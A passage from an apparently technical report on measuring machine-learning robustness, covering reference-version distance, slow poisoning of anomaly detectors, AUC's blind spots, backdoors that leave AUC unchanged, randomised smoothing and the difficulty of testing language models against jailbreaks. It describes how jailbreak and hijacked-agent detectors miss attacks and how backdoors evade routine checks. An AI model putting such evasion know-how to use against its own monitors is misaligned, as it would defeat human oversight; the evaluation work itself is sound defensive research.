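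To account for random variation in a model's answers, the provider can first compare the reference version with itself, then count only differences beyond that baseline as change. It can also collect many answers to each question from both versions and compare their success rates. Gao and colleagues' equality test corrects for random variation too.

A provider with access to both versions' word probabilities can avoid this sampling noise by calculating the output divergence at each position in a text. However, the divergence may be large even when there are no negative flips, for example when the new version answers "12" where the old one wrote "The answer is 12". A direct comparison also requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens.

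In language models, the counterpart of a robustness negative flip is an attack prompt that fails against the old version but works against the new one. Replaying old attack prompts would find some of these, but as with images, a fair test has to search for new attacks against each version.

### Choosing the reference version

The most accurate earlier version of a model may not be the most robust. Among the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers that Angioni and colleagues compared, the least robust was the third most accurate, and the second most robust was the second least accurate. An operator who chose the reference version by accuracy could therefore be measuring robustness as closeness to a fragile model.

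The reference version may also be compromised. If the provider mistakenly adopts the filter with its threshold at 1.55 as its reference, leaving the damage in place gives a distance of zero. Moving the threshold back to 0 changes the verdict on 35.2% of mail and produces negative flips on 7.7%, all of them legitimate messages that the damaged filter delivered and the repaired one blocks. A strict limit on distance would therefore prevent the repair.

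The operator could choose the reference version using other evidence, such as a valid signature, training records and results on trusted data. These checks would catch the damaged threshold but not a well-hidden backdoor. If a new version inherited the backdoor, its small distance from the old one would be falsely reassuring.

### Many small steps

An attacker can also stay within a limit on each update by changing the model slowly. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector of unusual traffic on Abilene, a network with 12 main sites. The detector learned the four main patterns of variation in normal traffic and flagged traffic that departed too far from them. Before flooding a route, the attacker sent irregular junk traffic along it to poison the detector's training data.

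Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the later floods. When junk data increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% for one week, the detector missed 24%. In a slower attack, which the researchers called "Boiling Frog", traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, and the later flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then developed a defence for this kind of detector in *Antidote*.

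Small changes made over many weeks would also defeat a limit on the distance between successive versions. Suppose the spam filter's provider rejects any weekly update that changes more than 2% of verdicts, and an attacker raises the threshold by 0.05 a week. Each update changes at most about 1.2% of verdicts, so the provider accepts them all. After 20 weeks the threshold is 1, and the filter misses half of all spam.

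A second limit, on the distance from a fixed reference version, would help. A 5% limit on disagreement with the original filter would stop the attack at the fifth update. But it would also block the filter with two scores, which is much better than the original and disagrees with it on 13.3% of mail. Exceeding the limit should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic rejection. If the review approves the new version, the provider can make it the next fixed reference, but an attacker could then change the filter's decisions on up to another 5% of mail without exceeding the limit.

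Benign updates can accumulate losses too. Angioni and colleagues applied robustness-congruent training to four successive ImageNet updates and found negative flip rates of 1.84%, 2.30%, 2.30% and 2.42%, each relative to the previous version. An image that the original version got right and the final version gets wrong must have flipped in at least one of these updates. The total loss since the original version could therefore be as high as 8.9%, the sum of the four rates, although no single update lost more than 2.5%.

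### When distance is evidence about robustness

Distance is most informative when the tester trains the same model with and without a disturbance and keeps everything else the same. In the earlier example, an attacker adds messages with a score of −9 to the training data. With 20 such messages, the filter that uses class averages disagrees with its undisturbed version on 20.0% of mail, while the filter that uses class medians disagrees with its own undisturbed version on only 3.1%. These distances are direct evidence that the filter with medians is more robust to this attack.

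Training usually involves random choices, so the tester also needs to know how much two versions differ without any disturbance. If two models trained on the same clean data give different outputs for 3% of inputs, a 3% difference after poisoning is not evidence of harm.

In practice, a new version may differ from the last in its data, architecture and training settings all at once. The distance between the two versions then shows only that the model has changed. Negative flips on trusted examples show that some of the change is harmful, and robustness negative flips show that attacks now succeed on examples where they used to fail, but neither identifies the cause.

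Even in a controlled experiment, the tester must report both the distance and how well the undisturbed reference version works. A filter that rejects every message, whatever its training data, would always have a distance of zero but would be useless.

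## ROC curves and AUC as measures of robustness

Besides distance from an earlier version, Ramirez and colleagues propose measuring robustness with the ROC curve and the area under it (AUC). Researchers still use AUC this way. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing combinations of defences, measures robustness to outliers and poisoned training data by AUC and the share of attacks that succeed.

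### Building the curve from six messages

Suppose a filter gives three spam messages scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three legitimate ones scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold above 0.9, the filter rejects nothing, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both zero. A tester then lowers the threshold past one score at a time:

| Threshold just below | True positive rate | False positive rate |
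|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a stepped curve. Its height is 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9.

The tester can get the same number by counting pairs. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) calculates AUC as the number of positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, divided by the total number of such pairs. Three spam and three legitimate messages make nine pairs. Only the pair with the spam message at 0.4 and the legitimate message at 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

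In the report's recurring spam filter example, the score of a random spam message minus the score of a random legitimate message is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. This difference is positive 92.1% of the time, so the AUC is 0.921.

Suppose a spammer edits the message that scored 0.8 until it scores 0.25. It used to outscore all three legitimate messages and now outscores only one, so AUC falls from 8/9 to 6/9. The fall is evidence about robustness, but neither AUC is on its own. A filter whose AUC drops from 0.95 to 0.60 under attack is less robust than one whose AUC drops from 0.85 to 0.83, even though its AUC was higher before the attack. To measure the effect of poisoning, the tester compares models trained with and without the poisoned data on the same test inputs. For evasion, the tester compares a single model's AUC on the original and altered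 inputs.

### The case for AUC

A tester can calculate AUC before anyone has chosen a threshold. This is useful when a spam filter's customers want different thresholds. A law firm, for instance, worries more about losing real mail than a student does. AUC can also help explain a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls and AUC does not, the scores still separate the classes as well as before, and moving the threshold may be enough to fix the filter.

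AUC also does not depend on the proportions of the two classes. Doubling the amount of legitimate mail in a test doubles the number of pairs, but the expected share of pairs in the right order stays the same. Testers can therefore include many attacks without distorting the result.

AUC can show that a detector fails completely on new data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied software that looks for signs that someone has taken control of an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email. When they trained several detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance, so the problem was more than a badly placed threshold. This included a type of detector that reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the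 second collection.

### Spam, fingerprints and intrusions under attack

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) used ROC curves to compare three kinds of system with and without a simulated attack.

For spam filters, they used partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve where the false positive rate is 10% or less. Its largest possible value is 0.1. They chose this measure because blocking real mail does much more harm than delivering spam, so nobody would run a filter with a higher false positive rate.

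Eight spam filters were trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. They used two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew the weight of every word, and inserted or disguised whichever words lowered a message's spam score most. Performance was measured by partial AUC, the area under the part of the ROC curve where a filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well. As the spammer changed more words, their partial AUCs fell at very different rates, reaching zero after 30 to 50 changes. At that point, a filter could catch spam only by blocking more than 10% of legitimate mail. Logistic regression with 20,000 words performed best throughout the attack, which a test on ordinary mail would not have shown.

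The biometric system combined a face match with a fingerprint match. Many people believed such systems were safer because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues gave each impostor a perfect copy of one trait, which they acknowledge may be too pessimistic. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors, a copied face raised the share of impostors accepted to 10%, and a copied fingerprint raised it to about 70%.

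In the third experiment, a network intrusion detector learned from 20,000 packets of normal traffic. The attacker added packets with the same mix of bytes as later intrusions, so that the detector would learn to accept those intrusions. The researchers compared two settings of the learning algorithm. The setting with the slightly better partial AUC on clean data had the lower one once about 1% of the training data was poisoned, while the other setting's partial AUC barely changed until more than 30% was poisoned. The researchers picked these two settings to make the contrast clear, so the result does not show how common such reversals are.

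These experiments are good evidence for comparing ROC curves with and without an attack. They are weaker evidence for using ordinary AUC, because the researchers used partial AUC in two of them and looked mainly at low false acceptance rates in the third.

### When the threshold fails

The earlier attack, which adds messages to the training data of the filter that uses class averages, lowers accuracy before it lowers AUC. After 24 added messages, accuracy is down to 74.4%, but AUC is still 0.921. AUC drops to 0.079 only with the 26th message, when the two sides of the threshold swap.

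Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) explain in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. If an attacker altered the spam filter's software to add 3 to every score, the filter would reject 97.7% of legitimate mail and have the same AUC. The researchers suggest reporting, alongside AUC, how much the true positive and true negative rates at a fixed threshold differ between datasets. They also suggest lowering the scores of all positives by increasing amounts and recalculating AUC each time. The spam filter's AUC falls to 0.760 if every spam score drops by 1, and to 0.5 if every spam score drops by 2.

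Thresholds can fail without any attack on the detector. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce material it would normally refuse. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model it monitored.

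They then reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, which exposed a different weakness. When MTK monitored Llama-3, it had an AUC of 0.918 on one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them. This can happen if, for example, every jailbreak scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no jailbreaks. MTK's results on Llama-2 came close to this pattern. It caught 11.4% of the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

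MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues ran it 50 times on a third model, Mistral, with different random choices each time. The share of these jailbreaks that it caught ranged from 0% to 100%, while its average AUC over all jailbreak families changed relatively little. The range was just as wide when they varied only the reference examples. AUC can therefore hide how sensitive a detector is to changes in its data.

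### Backdoors that leave AUC unchanged

AUC averages over all positive inputs, so it barely changes if an attack affects only a few of them. Suppose a backdoor gives any spam message with the trigger a lower score than all legitimate mail. If one spam message in 1,000 contains the trigger, an AUC of 0.921 would fall to 0.920.

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) measured how a backdoor attack affected the AUC of a model that looks for 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They added a three-by-three square of black pixels to 40% of the training images and labeled those images with a disease the attacker chose. On clean images, the backdoored model's best AUC was 0.851, compared with 0.846 for a model trained without the trigger. On images with the trigger, its best AUC was 0.704, judged against the true diagnoses.

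They also tested mixtures of images with and without the trigger. The best AUC was 0.852 with the trigger in 0.1% of the test images, 0.847 with 1%, 0.761 with 10% and 0.662 with 50%. A hospital that checked AUC on its normal stream of patients would probably miss an attacker who rarely used the backdoor. Testing triggered images separately would reveal the damage, but the hospital would need to know the trigger.

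In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), backdoored models that predict deaths in hospital had AUCs on clean data comparable to those of uncompromised models, although the trigger worked about 90% of the time. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measured accuracy instead of AUC, and found that backdoors in its image classifiers worked at least 96.7% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean data by at most 3.3 percentage points.

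### When attacks are rare

Because AUC does not depend on class proportions, it cannot show how many of a detector's alarms will be false. That number depends heavily on the base rate, the share of inputs that are hostile. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the base rate, *t* is the true positive rate and *f* is the false positive rate.

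A detector can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms when hostile inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 hostile ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are correct. Its AUC is still at least 0.98, because the true positive rate is at least 99% wherever the false positive rate is 1% or more.

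Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. More than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable for the application. Fewer ignored the base rate when interpreting results, an error the reviewers judged fully present in 10% of the papers. However, 77% of the papers' authors who replied to a survey agreed that this error occurs frequently in security research.

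Abbasi and colleagues found the same difficulty with detectors of hijacked agents. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks. In the 11 earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

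Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Twelve false alerts for each true one might be tolerable if an analyst can dismiss each in a few seconds, but much less so if every alert shuts down a customer's account.

### Alternatives to the full area

Arp and colleagues still consider AUC useful for comparing detectors, but recommend calculating it only up to a false positive rate the operator could tolerate. For the spam filter, the partial AUC up to a 10% false positive rate is 0.059 out of a possible 0.1, so the filter catches an average of 59% of spam over that range.

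The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is easier to interpret than AUC. If the spam filter can block at most 1% of legitimate mail, it catches 37.2% of spam, and if it can block at most 0.1%, it catches 13.8%. This measure can also be more sensitive to an attack. If an attack lowers every spam score by 1, AUC falls by less than a fifth, while the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate falls by three quarters, to 9.2%.

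*DetectAnyLLM* (2025), which describes a detector of machine-written text, keeps AUC as the main measure and adds the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues prefer the true positive rate as the main measure, reported for each family of attack, particularly at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, none of their jailbreak detectors that used a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over 12 families, although average AUCs were as high as 0.962. Estimating such low rates takes a lot of harmless test data. In a sample of 500 harmless prompts, 1% is only five, so a few unusual prompts can change the result noticeably.

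Ordinary AUC sometimes leads to the same choice of detector as a measure taken at a single operating point. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, compared AUC with the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. For eight of the nine anomaly types, the detector with the highest AUC also had the lowest false positive rate.

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (the true positive rate) as the threshold varies. Arp and colleagues recommend it for rare attacks. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) used it to test detection of malicious circuits hidden in computer chips, on a test set of 11,392 components, of which 0.63% were malicious. The best detector had an area under this curve of 0.637, compared with 0.0063 for guessing. With a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, it caught 55.6%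 of the malicious components and raised at most 11 false alarms.

Precision depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. If attacks are more common in the test than in use, precision will look too high. Testers also cannot fairly compare precision–recall areas from test sets with different proportions of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recalculate precision for attack rates from 1% to 10%. They also report AUC, because researchers disagree about whether the precision–recall area is generally better than AUC when one class is rare.

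Like AUC, partial AUC and the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate depend only on how the model ranks inputs. A precision–recall curve depends only on the ranking and the class proportions. None of these measures would change after the attack with 24 added messages. To detect that attack, the tester has to count the false negatives and false positives at the filter's actual threshold, without readjusting it to the test data.

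*REALIS* (2026) presents a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detectors caught an average of 72.1% of generated images in the validation set and 44.7% in a set called Expert. The false positive rate averaged 16% in both. On the Expert set, F1, which combines precision and recall at that threshold, ranked the detectors very differently from AUC, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35. F1 can also mislead on its own, since the detector with the second-best F1 flagged 59% of real images as generated.

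### Which losses AUC can register

The table compares the measures for several kinds of damage to the spam filter. The last two columns give error rates at the filter's threshold after the attack.

| Damage | AUC | Spam caught at a 1% false positive rate | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 37.2% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Every spam score falls by 1 | 0.760 | 9.2% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
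| Every legitimate score rises by 1 | 0.760 | 9.2% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 24 added training messages | 0.921 | 37.2% | 2.5% | 48.7% |
| 26 added training messages | 0.079 | Under 0.1% | 97.9% | 48.7% |
| Trigger in one spam message in 1,000 | 0.920 | 37.2% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Under the error account, AUC can fall when a model loses either integrity or availability, but the drop doesn't show which was lost. Lowering every spam score by 1 adds false negatives (an integrity loss), and raising every legitimate score by 1 adds false positives (an availability loss), but AUC falls to 0.760 in both cases. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) also follows the error account.

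On the protection account, AUC is at best indirect evidence. A fall in AUC may lead an engineer to discover tampering with the model, but the 24 messages were added without authorisation and do not change AUC. AUC also does not measure timely access. A filter that takes an hour to score each message has the same AUC as one that produces the same scores in a millisecond.

AUC best fits the behaviour account of robustness, because it measures how well a model still ranks inputs after a particular disturbance. A large fall in AUC under attack is strong evidence that the model is not robust to that attack. A stable AUC is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the best threshold may have changed, the damage may affect only a few inputs, or the tester may have used a weak attack.

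AUC also requires a model that outputs a score and a task with two classes. Nwadike and colleagues had to pool the results for 14 diseases to get a single figure, and Arp and colleagues warn that common ways of averaging over several classes can misrepresent the small ones. If a model returns only a predicted class, the tester can plot only one point on the ROC curve.

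## Accuracy under attack, certified bounds, and whether robustness is a separate property

Many security researchers judge a model's robustness by its performance under the worst disturbance within a stated limit. This standard is stricter than measuring the drop in AUC under one particular attack, because it covers every attack within the limit, including those nobody has tried.

### The worst permitted change

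Let the attack strength ε be the largest change an attacker may make to an input. Accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs *x* for which the model gives the right answer on every altered input *x*′ within distance ε of *x*. If the model gets any *x*′ wrong, *x* counts as a failure, even if the model classifies *x* itself correctly.

Tests of image classifiers mostly use two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few values or a small change to many.

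A tester can calculate the spam filter's accuracy under attack exactly, because the worst change always moves a message's score straight towards the threshold. The table compares this worst case with two milder ones.

| Largest change to a score | Worst change to every message | Worst change to spam only | One random change to every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
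| 1 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 72.9% |

The third column is the more realistic one for a spam filter, since people who send legitimate mail rarely try to get it blocked.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large neural network, so testers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still gets right. Every failure the attack finds is real, but a better attack might find more. The result is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and it can be far above the true figure. A tester who tried one random change of up to 1 on each message would report 80.5% for the spam filter, when the true figure is 50%.

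The simplest common attack on networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes which direction of change in each input value raises the model's loss, then moves every value by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the input back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically.

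The choice of attack can change measured accuracy substantially. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the same training method gave 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at a strength of 8/255. Networks trained to resist FGSM at that strength had 84.89% accuracy on clean inputs and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

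*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that most proposed defences were soon found to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. Biggio and Roli describe an early case in *Wild Patterns* (2017). In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive attack they could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. They suggested that the detector's nonlinear boundary protected it. Biggio, Roli and others then designed a gradient-based attack for nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

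### Accuracy as the attack gets stronger

A model that compares well with others at one attack strength can do badly at another. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend security evaluation curves, which plot a model's performance against attack strength, such as the size of an input change or the number of poisoned training examples. The curves of two classifiers can cross, as they did for the two settings of the intrusion detector that Biggio and colleagues poisoned.

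One example comes from the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 objects. One version of its classifier rejected any image whose features were too far from those of the training images. This helped against small changes but caused a few extra mistakes on unaltered images. It stopped helping against larger changes, because the altered image's features looked just like those of the object the attacker wanted the robot to see. Testing the defence only at a single, low attack strength would have made it look much better than it was.

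A model's true accuracy under attack can never rise as the allowed change grows, because an attacker who may make a large change may also make a smaller one. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has failed to find some changes that cause errors.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, reduce the curve to one number. If *f*(ε) is the accuracy at strength ε, their measure over the range from ε₀ to ε₁ is

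*R* = (area under *f* from ε₀ to ε₁) / (*f*(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)).

This area is 1 for a model that loses no accuracy over the range and close to 0 for one that fails on almost everything. It is unrelated to the area under the ROC curve, despite the similar name. Dividing by *f*(ε₀) lets them compare models that start from different accuracies, which they needed because their networks reached about 99% on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks of each of three types on each dataset and concluded that the CIFAR-10 networks were inherently less robust.

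*R* depends on the range of attack strengths. In the worst-case column of the spam filter's table, it is 0.81 for strengths from 0 to 1 and 0.59 for 0 to 2. The division also removes information an operator needs, since a filter that rejects every message is 50% accurate at every strength and scores a perfect 1. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that comparing a two-class task with a ten-class task is misleading, because guessing gives different accuracies, and that the measure does not certify anything. They used only FGSM, and some of their CIFAR-10 curves rose again at high strengths, so their values of *R* are upper bounds too. Anyone who reports the area should print the curve next to it.

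### Randomised smoothing

Certified bounds exist for altered inputs as well as for flipped labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain them by building a smoothed classifier from an existing one. The smoothed classifier returns the answer the original is most likely to give after normally distributed noise is added to the input. They call the standard deviation of the noise, *s*, the noise level.

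To certify a prediction, the tester follows these steps:

1. Run the original classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common answer, A.
2. Run it on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often it answers A.
3. Use that count to calculate *p*A, a lower bound on the probability of A that holds with 99.9% confidence. The probability of any other answer is then at most *p*B = 1 − *p*A.
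4. If *p*A is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise return A, with the guarantee that it remains the smoothed classifier's answer for any change to the input with an ℓ2 length below

*R* = (*s*/2) × (*q*(*p*A) − *q*(*p*B)).

Here *R* is the certified radius, and *q* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, *q*(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. If *s* is 0.5, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

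The proof works because a small change to the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. Suppose the attacker shifts the input by a distance *d*. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers that answer A with probability *p*A before the shift, the one whose probability of A falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability of A falls to Φ(*q*(*p*A) − *d*/*s*), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above 1/2 until *d* reaches *s* × *q*(*p*A), which equals the radius when *p*B is 1 − *p*A. They also prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about the classifier.

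The spam filter is a good check on the radius formula because its boundary is flat. With a noise level of 0.5, 94.5% of the noisy copies of a message that scores 0.8 stay above the threshold. Since *q*(0.945) is 1.6, the radius is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which is the message's distance from the threshold.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies to at least that radius. Apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate, it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the true figure for a smoothed classifier lies somewhere between its certified accuracy and its accuracy against the best available attack. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got these results, among others:

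| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

The guarantee covers every change within the radius, whatever its cause, and holds for any original classifier. But it applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who certifies a model and then runs it without the noise has no guarantee. A certified answer can also be incorrect, because the guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same within the radius. Each certificate applies to one input and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

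The ℓ2 distance limits the guarantee further. A change of length 1.0 could alter one colour value by 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. But changing all 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image by a single step gives a length of 1.5, so a certificate with a radius of 1.0 does not cover that change, even though it is barely visible.

Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used. Taking more samples only gradually increases the largest radius that can be certified. Even if the model classifies all 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the certified radius is at most about 3.8 times the noise level.

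In everyday use, the smoothed classifier can work with far fewer samples, but it then abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could make it abstain much more often with changes slightly smaller than the radius, which might leave users without an answer even though it would not produce a wrong one.

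Later researchers have extended certification to other attacks and architectures. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adapts smoothing to poisoned labels, and *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a certifiably robust version of the vision transformer, a common type of image network. LipShiFT's developers also tested it with AutoAttack, but they reported that it was not yet competitive with the best certified models.

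### Image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The standard comparison of empirical defences is RobustBench, an online leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack at the same strength. Using one attack for all models prevents developers from choosing a weak one, but they may build defences that stop AutoAttack and little else. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, each designed to defeat a particular defence.

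*Auto-ART* (2026) lists several CIFAR-10 models from the March 2026 leaderboard, tested at an ℓ∞ strength of 8/255. One had a clean accuracy of 88.74% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 66.10%, and another had 93.69% and 63.89%. These examples are not the leaderboard's highest scores, but they show how large the gap between clean and attacked accuracy remains on small photographs in ten classes. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls even this kind of robustness "largely unsolved".

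Progress may also have slowed because researchers have moved on. *VanillaBench* (2026) used 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at the same strength, and the most recent dated from 2024. This is weak evidence because a leaderboard can miss new work, but it fits Rando and colleagues' observation that the field has shifted to language models.

Auto-ART also offers quicker checks. One looks for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction although adversarial examples exist. It detected 11 of 12 configurations known to have the problem, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. Another, a score called RDI, ranked ten models in much the same order as AutoAttack, with a rank correlation of 0.82. These checks can help a developer decide which models to test thoroughly, but an upper bound from AutoAttack is already optimistic, and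 a quick estimate of that bound adds further error.

### Why language models are harder to test

Measuring accuracy under attack requires a right answer for each input, a limit on the attacker, and a good way to search for attacks within that limit. Rando and colleagues argue that all three are missing for language models.

A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces harmful text, but harmful text has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss the attacks that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so testers have to measure usefulness as well, and usefulness is partly a matter of opinion.

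Tests on images limit how much an attacker can change the picture so that the right answer stays the same, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. Tests of language models have no such limit because developers want the model never to give certain instructions, whatever the prompt. Attackers may therefore write anything, and in some tests they may even retrain the model.

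The search for attacks is also harder, because an attacker can't follow the gradient by changing a word a tiny amount, as they can with a pixel. Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, say that attacks written by people still beat automated ones. A failed automated attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes tests hard to repeat.

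Rando and colleagues also consider arguments against their own position. One is that bounded changes to images were always a simplified problem, so the difficulty may only mean that researchers have started on the real one. Another is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be average-case progress, but hold that worst-case security has barely improved. They propose studying narrow, formally defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding, and accepting looser demonstrations when the aim is to reveal an immediate danger. This is sensible, though a model that passed a narrow test, such as one limited to prompts of a fixed length, could still be easy to jailbreak in practice.

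### The case for average performance

An operator who worries mainly about disturbances such as fog, dirt on a lens or cheap microphones has good reason to measure a model's average performance across them rather than its worst-case performance, because no attacker is choosing them to make the model fail.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a model robust if changes within a specified domain do not push its performance below a permitted level. Both the domain and the level depend on the application. For a traffic-sign reader, the domain might include snow, and they expect a clinical system to be allowed less error than a spam filter.

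A simple measure of robustness divides accuracy after a disturbance by clean accuracy. Another, from Hendrycks and Dietterich, averages a model's errors over several kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, relative to the errors of an older network called AlexNet. Effective robustness, from Taori and colleagues, corrects for the fact that models with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better on unfamiliar data. If models with 90% clean accuracy typically score 75% on a new set of photographs, a model with the same clean accuracy that scores 80% has an effective robustness of five percentage points.

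Worst-case scores can also lead to a poor choice of model. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) weighs performance with and without an attack by how likely an attack is. If *P* is the share of inputs that someone attacks, a more robust model is worth having only if

gain under attack > ((1 − *P*)/*P*) × loss without an attack.

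Of the two CIFAR-10 models from Auto-ART's list, the one with the higher accuracy under attack is 2.21 percentage points more accurate on attacked images and 4.95 points less accurate on the rest. It makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than 69% of all images, but a leaderboard sorted by accuracy under attack would rank it first regardless. The 69% threshold assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, and a mistake that an attacker has chosen may do far more harm than an ordinary one.

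Average performance is a poor guide when someone is looking for failures. Suppose only one permitted change in 1,000 makes a filter deliver a particular spam message. The filter is 99.9% reliable on that message, but a spammer who can try 3,000 random changes has a 95% chance of getting it delivered. Benchmarks such as *PRBench* (2025) have begun to standardise tests of this kind of reliability, called probabilistic robustness. The results are useful if the tester also reports how many attempts an attacker could make.

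### How fragile a single prediction is

All these measures describe a model's results over a whole test set. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, instead measure how much error in the model's own probabilities a single prediction could tolerate. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, their measure is

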